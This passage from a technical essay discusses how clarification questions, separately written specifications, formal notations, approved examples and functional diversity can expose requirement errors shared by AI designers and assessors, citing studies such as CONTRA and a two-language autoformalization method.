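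Li and colleagues did not study assessors, so their results do not show how clarification affects errors that a designer and an assessor share. If the assessor works from the designer's conversation, it will also lack the requirements the designer never asked about. Giving the assessor its own conversation might uncover some of those requirements, but it could also miss the same questions as the designer.

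Lauterbach proposed an experiment in which some developers would receive every answer and others would receive answers only to their own questions. It was meant to test whether several teams improve a specification more than one does, but counting the faults that developers in each group had in common would also show how broadcasting answers affects shared errors.

### Choosing questions that change what the program does

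A client has limited patience, so an agent that asks about everything may get careless answers. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the questions that matter. A model first lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers. It then discards those unrelated to the program's behaviour and those the requirement already answers. To discard a question as already answered, it must quote the text that answers it.

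For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and runs all six on at least seven shared inputs. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs in a group produce it. The method keeps the question if the two groups give different outputs on at least one input. The model then chooses up to five of the kept questions to ask, and drops any that earlier replies have made unnecessary.

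This is more selective than looking for disagreement among programs written from the same requirement, because ordinary bugs also make programs disagree. Fang and colleagues compared several methods on programming tasks for which a benchmark lists the questions an agent needs to ask. The table gives averages over four agents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5-mini.

| Method | Needed questions that it asked | Share of its questions that were needed |
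|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to ask if necessary | 19% | 42% |
| Comparing programs written from the same requirement | 28% | 17% |
| CONTRA | 38% | 45% |

CONTRA is clearly the best of the three, but it still missed 62% of the needed questions. Half of the needed questions survived the earlier checks, but the final choice dropped some of them. Only 22% of the surviving questions were needed. The comparison of programs also removes some needed questions. Without it, the agent based on GPT-5-mini asked 39% of the needed questions instead of 35%, but the share of its questions that were needed fell from 36% to 28%.

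The overlapping air limits for the dialysis machine show how CONTRA could discard a good question. The two groups of programs would behave differently only on an input with a flow of exactly 200 mL/min and an amount of air between the two limits. If the model tried only flows of 100 and 300 mL/min, both groups would agree and CONTRA would drop the question. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. For a safety requirement, a client should keep such a question unless someone can explain why the answer doesn't matter.

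Whether the client can answer also matters. Fang and colleagues mention work by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, also from 2026, that trains agents to consider this as well as a question's relevance. Describing a situation often makes a question answerable. The owner of the water tank may not know whether "level" means the mean or the root mean square, but can probably decide whether the pumps should stop when waves keep the average at 101 metres. An input on which the programs differ is a good starting point for such a question.

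### Running the process

For each group of requirements, the client should first name the person who may decide what they mean. For the dialysis machine, a clinician might decide the air limits and an engineer the format of an alarm signal. Anyone else may answer a question only by quoting text that settles it. A coordinator who passes on a decision should name the person who made it, so that others can tell it from the coordinator's own reading.

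The question should describe a case and ask what the system should do. It should not ask the customer to confirm the designer's view, because a busy customer may agree without considering the alternative. "Should the machine stop at 200 mL/min with 0.25 mL of air?" is still slightly leading. "Should it stop or keep pumping?" is better, and the customer should also be able to answer "neither" or "I need to find out".

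Coordinators should be slow to dismiss a question as a design question. A Virginia team asked the NASA coordinators whether to include failed sensors when averaging a conversion factor. The coordinators told the team to use its judgement because methods of calculation were a design question. The dispute continued until Announcement VII specified that only working sensors counted. If two methods can give different outputs, the customer needs to decide which output is right or how much difference is acceptable.

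A useful record lets someone apply the answer without reading the whole conversation. The table shows an example record for the dialysis machine, with an invented ruling.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | At a flow of exactly 200 mL/min with 0.25 mL of air, should the machine stop or keep pumping? |
| Reason for asking | Two overlapping bands give limits of 0.2 mL and 0.3 mL |
| Ruling | Keep pumping, because the 0.3 mL limit applies at 200 mL/min |
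| Decided by | Name, role and date |
| New wording | 0.2 mL for flows below 200 mL/min; 0.3 mL for flows from 200 to 400 mL/min inclusive |
| Separating input | Flow 200 mL/min, air 0.25 mL: keeps pumping |
| Earlier answers cancelled | None |

The separating input is the most valuable entry. The client can easily check that each designer has applied the correction by running this input on every design and comparing the output with the ruling. The last entry prevents the confusion over superseded announcements that the NASA teams experienced. The new wording should also replace the old in a single current specification, because an AI agent that receives both may follow either one.

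The designer should receive the ruling and the revised text together. I would not give the assessor the ruling straight away. 

The assessor should first see only the revised text and write down the expected result for the separating input. If that result matches the ruling, the new wording probably works. If it doesn't, the wording still misleads at least one careful reader, and the client learns this before the design depends on it. The assessor can then see the ruling and test the design against it. None of these studies tested this arrangement, but it takes little effort and keeps some of the protection lost when the assessor receives every answer at once.

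The assessor doesn't need the designer's argument for a particular reading. Seeing that argument, like seeing the finished design, could make that reading seem the only possible one. But the assessor should be free to challenge a ruling, and a challenge should go back to the person who made the ruling, as the North Carolina team's objections eventually did.

### When an AI system answers for the author

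An AI system that answers routine questions for a client can make mistakes even when it has the complete requirements, as the simulated client in SWE-Clar did. The reviewing agent asked for changes to 561 of 4,418 replies. About 300 of these were wrong in the first draft. After revision, about 58 were wrong, including about 16 that had been right before. These error counts are minimums, since they leave out any wrong replies that the reviewer approved immediately.

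Review helped, but the reviewer could compare each reply with the complete requirements. In an ordinary project, the AI system answering questions would often have only the specification that caused the question. A second system could check whether the answer was consistent with that text, but not whether it was what the customer wanted. In SWE-Clar, the client and the reviewer were also the same model, so the reviewer may have approved some replies because it made the same mistake as the client.

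An AI system can safely find and quote a passage that answers a question, combine duplicate questions, and propose separating inputs. If the text does not answer the question, the system should pass it to the customer. Otherwise it might choose 0.2 mL for the dialysis machine because the smaller limit looks more cautious, and send that answer to the designer and the assessor. Without that answer, the two might have disagreed at 200 mL/min, and somebody would have asked the customer.

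## Giving the assessor a different statement of the requirements

Clarification improves the text that the designer and the assessor share. A client can also give the assessor a different statement of what the system should do. If the two statements are misleading in different places, a designer's misreading should show up as a disagreement between the designer and the assessor.

The table lists four options, starting with the one closest to the designer's text, and shows which causes of common faults each can expose. The entries are judgements, since none of the experiments below compares all four.

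| The assessor works from | Ambiguity | Omissions and errors in the text | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same text in another notation | Often | Some gaps and contradictions, but not wrong values | Sometimes |
| A second specification, written separately from the same needs | Usually | Usually, unless both writers make the same mistake | Sometimes |
| Examples approved by the people who want the system | In the cases covered | In the cases covered | In the cases covered |
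| Results in the world | If the effect is measurable | If the effect is measurable | If the effect is measurable |

### The same text in another notation

Translating a requirement into a formal notation forces the translator to settle points that prose can leave open. The dialysis machine's band "0 to 200 mL/min" has to become either "less than 200" or "at most 200", and a careful translator will ask which is meant. The method takes fairly little effort, although someone on the project must be able to read the notation. It fails when the translator makes the choice without noticing it, because the formal text then contains a precise version of the misreading.

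Two experiments in the 1980s used more than one specification. For one, reported in *A Specification-Oriented Multi-Version Software Experiment* (1983), Kelly and Avizienis obtained 18 versions of a program from three specifications, written in the formal language OBJ, the semi-formal PDL and English. Knight and Leveson report that the experiment found 21 related faults. Avizienis explains that the three specifications were derived together, and Knight and Leveson add that one person wrote them all, so their independence was "syntactic only". Any misconception the writer had could have entered all three, so the experiment is evidence about different notations but not about independently written specifications.

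The reactor-protection project PODS had a similar weakness. According to Bishop and colleagues, one of its main aims was to evaluate a specification language called X-SPEX. The English team worked informally from the customer's text, while the Norwegian and Finnish teams translated it into X-SPEX. Simcox (1988), in a memorandum also called *Software Fault Tolerance*, attributes six of the seven faults that survived acceptance testing to the customer's specification and one to the formal specification.

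Both of the faults that two teams shared were in the Norwegian and Finnish programs. We would expect this if teams that use the same notation tend to misread the same things, but two faults are very little evidence. If each had been equally likely to affect any of the three pairs of teams, both would have affected this pair one time in nine.

Bishop concludes that relatively formal notations reduced faults from ambiguity and incompleteness. Bishop is less convinced that projects should routinely use several specifications, because their effect on common design faults is uncertain and the specifications might not be equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, also see no clear reason to expect different specification languages to help much more than separate teams alone.

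Littlewood and Strigini find stronger, though anecdotal, evidence in a later experiment. McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly (1992), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications on Program Diversity*, examined nine versions of a communication protocol written from specifications in three formal languages. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the versions from one of the specifications tended to share details that the other versions lacked, although the investigators could not identify a direct cause. If a notation influences its readers in this way, the designer and the assessor should work from specifications in different notations.

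Littlewood and Strigini expect the most from notations that lead people to see the problem differently. For example, one specification could list the operations to carry out, while another states a property that the result must have.

Stating a difficult requirement as a property can also help. Many AI-written launch interceptor programs computed the wrong circle when checking whether three points fit in a circle of a permitted radius. An assessor can avoid that calculation, because the points fit if some centre is no further than the permitted radius from any of them. For example, with a permitted radius of 3, the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) fit because the centre (2, 0) is at distances of 2, 2 and 0.5 from them. Any program that reports otherwise is wrong. A solver can search for such a centre without anyone having to choose the right geometric formula.

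### One model working in two languages

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, by Dai, Liu and colleagues, describes a way to get two different formal statements of the same requirement from a single AI model. The model writes the requirement in two artificial languages, which are built so that the model cannot carry the structure of its answer from one to the other.

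The method has four steps:

1. The model formalizes the task in ordinary logic until it has ten valid attempts, called seeds.
2. A program cuts the seeds into fragments, which become the building blocks of a language. It does this twice, with different cuts, to make languages A and B. Each seed can be written in both languages, but its structure is different in each.
3. The model formalizes the task ten times in each language.
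4. A solver compares the results. The method accepts a formalization only if the solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

Suppose a seed has the form "if p then q". Language A might build it from two blocks, "if p then …" and "q", and language B from three, "if … then …", "p" and "q". Replacing each A block with one B block would not produce the same statement, so the model has to work out again how to express the requirement. The hope is that this makes it less likely to repeat a mistake.

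The task HumanEval/135 is to find the last position in a list at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or to return −1 if there is none. Positions count from 0, so the answer for 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 is 1. The task description is clear, but the model Qwen3.6-Flash often formalized it wrongly. The most common version, in 8 of 30 samples, allowed the answer to be either the right position or −1, whatever the list. Just 5 samples correctly allowed −1 only when no number in the list is smaller than the one before it.

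A vote among the 30 samples would choose the wrong version, which matters if an assessor uses that version to check a program. Dai and colleagues give the example of a faulty program that searches backwards from the end of the list but stops before position 1. It returns −1 for 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, and the winning formalization accepts this answer. With the two languages, the method accepted only correct formalizations, which reject this answer.

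Dai and colleagues compared the method with voting on short programming tasks from HumanEval+ and harder competition problems from LiveCodeBench. They used GPT-5.4 mini, and Qwen3.6-Flash with and without extended reasoning. A formalization counted as correct if it rejected no correct output in the tests and caught every faulty program, though the solver could leave up to a fifth of the checks on correct outputs undecided. The table shows averages over the three model settings, and its second row weights every task with an accepted formalization equally.

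| | HumanEval+: voting | HumanEval+: two languages | LiveCodeBench: voting | LiveCodeBench: two languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an accepted formalization | 73% | 30% | 49% | 9% |
| Accepted formalizations that were correct | 37% | 58% | 23% | 48% |

Across both benchmarks, the share of accepted formalizations that were correct rose from 30% to 53%, a gain of 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 38).

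Some of the gain comes from the method accepting far fewer formalizations than voting does. For every 100 HumanEval+ tasks, voting accepts roughly 27 correct formalizations and 46 wrong ones, while the two-language method accepts about 17 correct and 13 wrong, so nearly half of what it accepts is still wrong. The tasks on which the two languages agree are probably easier than average, so voting might also do better on those. Accepting fewer formalizations is still useful to an assessor if a person checks the tasks the method leaves unresolved.

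Using different artificial languages made the model's errors only slightly less alike. When two formalizations of a HumanEval+ task were both wrong, they had the same meaning 25% of the time if both were in ordinary logic and 22% of the time if they were in different artificial languages. On LiveCodeBench, the figures were 10% and 6%.

Dai and colleagues also tried a simpler version that divided the seeds at random and built one language from each half. This reduced the share of accepted formalizations that were correct by 15%, or by 34.5% when every task had equal weight. So it matters how the two languages are built. But the simpler version dropped two requirements: that a seed have a different structure in each language, and that both languages be able to express every seed. The comparison can't show how much each contributed.

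The full method used about 1.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as voting. This small increase is justified for an important requirement if the client has the tools to run the method.

The artificial languages can also expose an omission in the requirements. The task in HumanEval/154 is to check whether one word contains another word or any rotation of it (moving letters from the front to the back, so that "abc" becomes "bca"). The text doesn't mention an empty second word. Of Qwen3.6-Flash's 22 valid formalizations in ordinary logic, 13 gave "true" for "abc" and an empty word, as the benchmark expects, and another group of two gave "false". In one artificial language, eight of ten formalizations belonged to the "false" group. In the other, all ten gave "true".

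The requirement would have seemed clear in either language alone. Comparing the two raised a specific question for the customer: what should happen if the second word is empty? Dai and colleagues found this case while inspecting results by hand. The method needs only one matching pair to accept a formalization, so a client should also check whether the most common answers in the two languages agree.

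The method still depends on what the model can get from the text. In 39% of the 216 failures, the method accepted something wrong, and in most of these none of the seeds was correct. It also can't detect a believable error in the text. If a typo had changed an air limit from 0.2 mL to 0.3 mL, the model would write 0.3 in both languages and the solver would prove that they agree.

Anything derived from one text can inherit its omissions and errors. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) cites the same principle from DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software: any work completed before the software versions diverge remains a possible source of common errors.

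### A second specification from the same needs

The assessor needs information from outside the designer's text to find errors in it. A second writer who has not read the first specification can talk to the people who want the system and write down what it must do. For the dialysis machine, a clinician might write, "At a flow of 200 mL/min or more, up to 0.3 mL of air is acceptable." A designer who had chosen the 0.2 mL limit at 200 mL/min would then fail the assessor's test, and the customer would have to decide which limit is correct.

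The possible benefit was large in the earlier invented example, but there is less evidence from practice. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues wrote two independent specifications in a formal language and used mathematical techniques to check that they were consistent. The check revealed faults, which the team repaired before anyone wrote the programs. Avizienis expected comparing specifications in two different formal languages to make them more dependable than was then possible.

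The main difficulty is keeping the documents equivalent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that "equivalent" can mean anything from bit-for-bit identical outputs to broad agreement with the system's goals, so the client must say which differences matter. Otherwise the assessor may reject a correct design because only one document rounds a temperature. They also warn that keeping several specifications consistent is generally thought to be much harder and more expensive than maintaining one, since people correct and change them throughout a project.

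Bishop thinks that, in practice, a project would use a single good specification method unless someone could show that the different specifications were mathematically equivalent. This is sensible for programs that run side by side and must produce the same output, but an assessor's document can cover only the requirements that would do the most harm if misread. It can also state limits that any acceptable design must respect without describing how the design should work. A partial statement like this is cheaper to produce, and the client doesn't have to pay for a second program. In PODS, according to Simcox, one complete program took nearly 1,000 hours and all three took nearly 2,300.

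Someone other than the designer and the assessor should compare the documents and take each difference to the customer. The customer's ruling may require a correction to both documents. If the customer forgets to correct one of them, the likely result is a false alarm, which is a nuisance but prompts someone to investigate.

A second specification fails when its writer repeats the first writer's mistake. Two writers who learned about the water tank from the same engineer might both leave out the waves. Two copies of an AI model that work from the same interview transcript have a similar problem. It would help if the second writer visited the tank or interviewed someone else, such as its operator.

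### Examples approved by the people who want the system

Many customers can't review a formal specification, but most can say what should happen in a particular situation. An approved example gives an input and the result the customer wants. The assessor can run the design on that input and compare its result with the approved one, without interpreting the requirement.

Examples can expose all three causes of common faults. All 20 of Jia and colleagues' programs for removing repeated connections shared a misreading that only an example revealed. Examples also let a customer help with a difficult requirement without knowing the geometry. Given a drawing of three points and a paper disc of the permitted radius, most people could check whether the disc covers the points.

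The main drawback is the time this takes customers, so a client should choose inputs on which plausible readings give different results. For HumanEval/154, one example with an empty second word is enough to choose between the two main readings. Dai and colleagues mention two studies from 2026 in which users are asked for this kind of judgement. Liu and colleagues query users, when necessary, to choose between candidate formalizations, and Mendoza and colleagues ask users to judge sequences of events on which the candidates differ.

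As with a request for clarification, the customer should supply the result before seeing what the designer or any model expects. An error in an approved example is particularly harmful because everyone will treat the example as authoritative, as happened with the incorrect acceptance test in PODS.

The client should withhold some approved examples from the designer. An AI designer will usually satisfy an example it has seen, but it may not have understood the rule. In Haing and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the programs that passed the visible test failed a hidden one. Hidden examples give the assessor independent evidence, as long as the designer had enough information to get them right. If the specification left out what a hidden example requires, the failure is a reason to correct the specification, not to blame the designer.

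An example specifies little beyond the correct output for its own input. The coding agents in the launch interceptor experiment received 15 worked examples, and many still computed the wrong circle. A client who approves what the dialysis machine does at 200 mL/min has not specified what it should do at 400. Clients may also forget unusual situations, so they should ask the people who operate the equipment what goes wrong in practice and turn the answers into examples.

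### Checking results in the world

The option furthest from the original specification is to check whether the system achieves its purpose. Engineers misread the water tank's four-second pump rule because they did not think about waves. A separate switch near the rim could stop the pumps whenever water reached it. Its designer needs to know that the tank must not overflow, but doesn't need to interpret the four-second rule.

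Bishop argues for using diversity at this higher level. Giving several teams the same specification subjects it to more scrutiny, which can reveal inconsistencies, ambiguities and omissions. But if its requirements are wrong, the teams may only achieve "high conformity to the wrong specification". Ashmore and colleagues likewise say that N-version programming cannot solve the problem of an incorrect requirement.

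Nuclear plants already use different means to achieve the same purpose. Bishop cites shutdown rods, boronated water and concrete containment, as well as Canadian CANDU reactors, in which two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms. According to a regulatory position quoted by the National Academies, if a common-mode failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different means of protection. That means may perform the same function or a different one, but the applicant must document why the same failure is unlikely to affect it.

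Littlewood and Strigini call this functional diversity. The protective systems typically measure different physical quantities, and may use different physical laws to determine when to act. For example, one might respond to pressure and another to temperature. Each needs its own specification, so a mistake in one won't necessarily appear in the other.

Two functionally diverse systems may not fail independently, despite the common claim that they do, because they protect the same plant and some conditions may be difficult for both. A violent disturbance, for example, might disrupt one system's pressure sensor and the other's temperature sensor at the same time. Functional diversity probably protects better than two programs written from one specification, but a client can't multiply the two systems' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

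A full second system is expensive, but a simple monitor may be enough. Littlewood and Strigini describe designs in which a main program controls the equipment and a much simpler one checks for unreasonable or unsafe results. The checker may be easier to get right, and its developers have to think about the problem differently.

For the dialysis machine, the monitor's specification could start from the amount of air that may safely reach the patient. Its developers would then have to ask over what period to add up small bubbles, which the original air-detection requirements leave open. An AI assessor could use the same safety limit to test the design in a simulation. But if the assessor builds the simulation from the original specification, the simulated machine may repeat the omission, so the client should compare the simulation with measurements from real equipment.

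A check on results fails if nobody measures the relevant harm, or if the check responds too late to prevent that harm. It may also interrupt a system that is working correctly. The client can learn from it that something is wrong without learning which requirement is the source of the problem. It therefore works best alongside tests of individual requirements, which make faults easier to diagnose and can find them before the equipment is in use.

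Some systems need less protection than this against errors in their specification. Bishop considers N-version programming reasonable where there is no practical alternative at the higher level and the requirements are well established, as in railway interlocking, which prevents conflicting train movements. Decades of use may have exposed most of the omissions and errors in such requirements, leaving implementation mistakes as the larger risk. An assessor working from the same text can catch many of those mistakes.

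A client should not treat a requirement as well established just because it has gone unquestioned for years. Every reader may have misunderstood it in the same way, as the engineers did with the water tank. Better evidence would be that systems built from the requirement have worked as users wanted under conditions like those of the new project. A pump rule that has worked for years in calm tanks would still need checking before anyone used it in a tank with waves.
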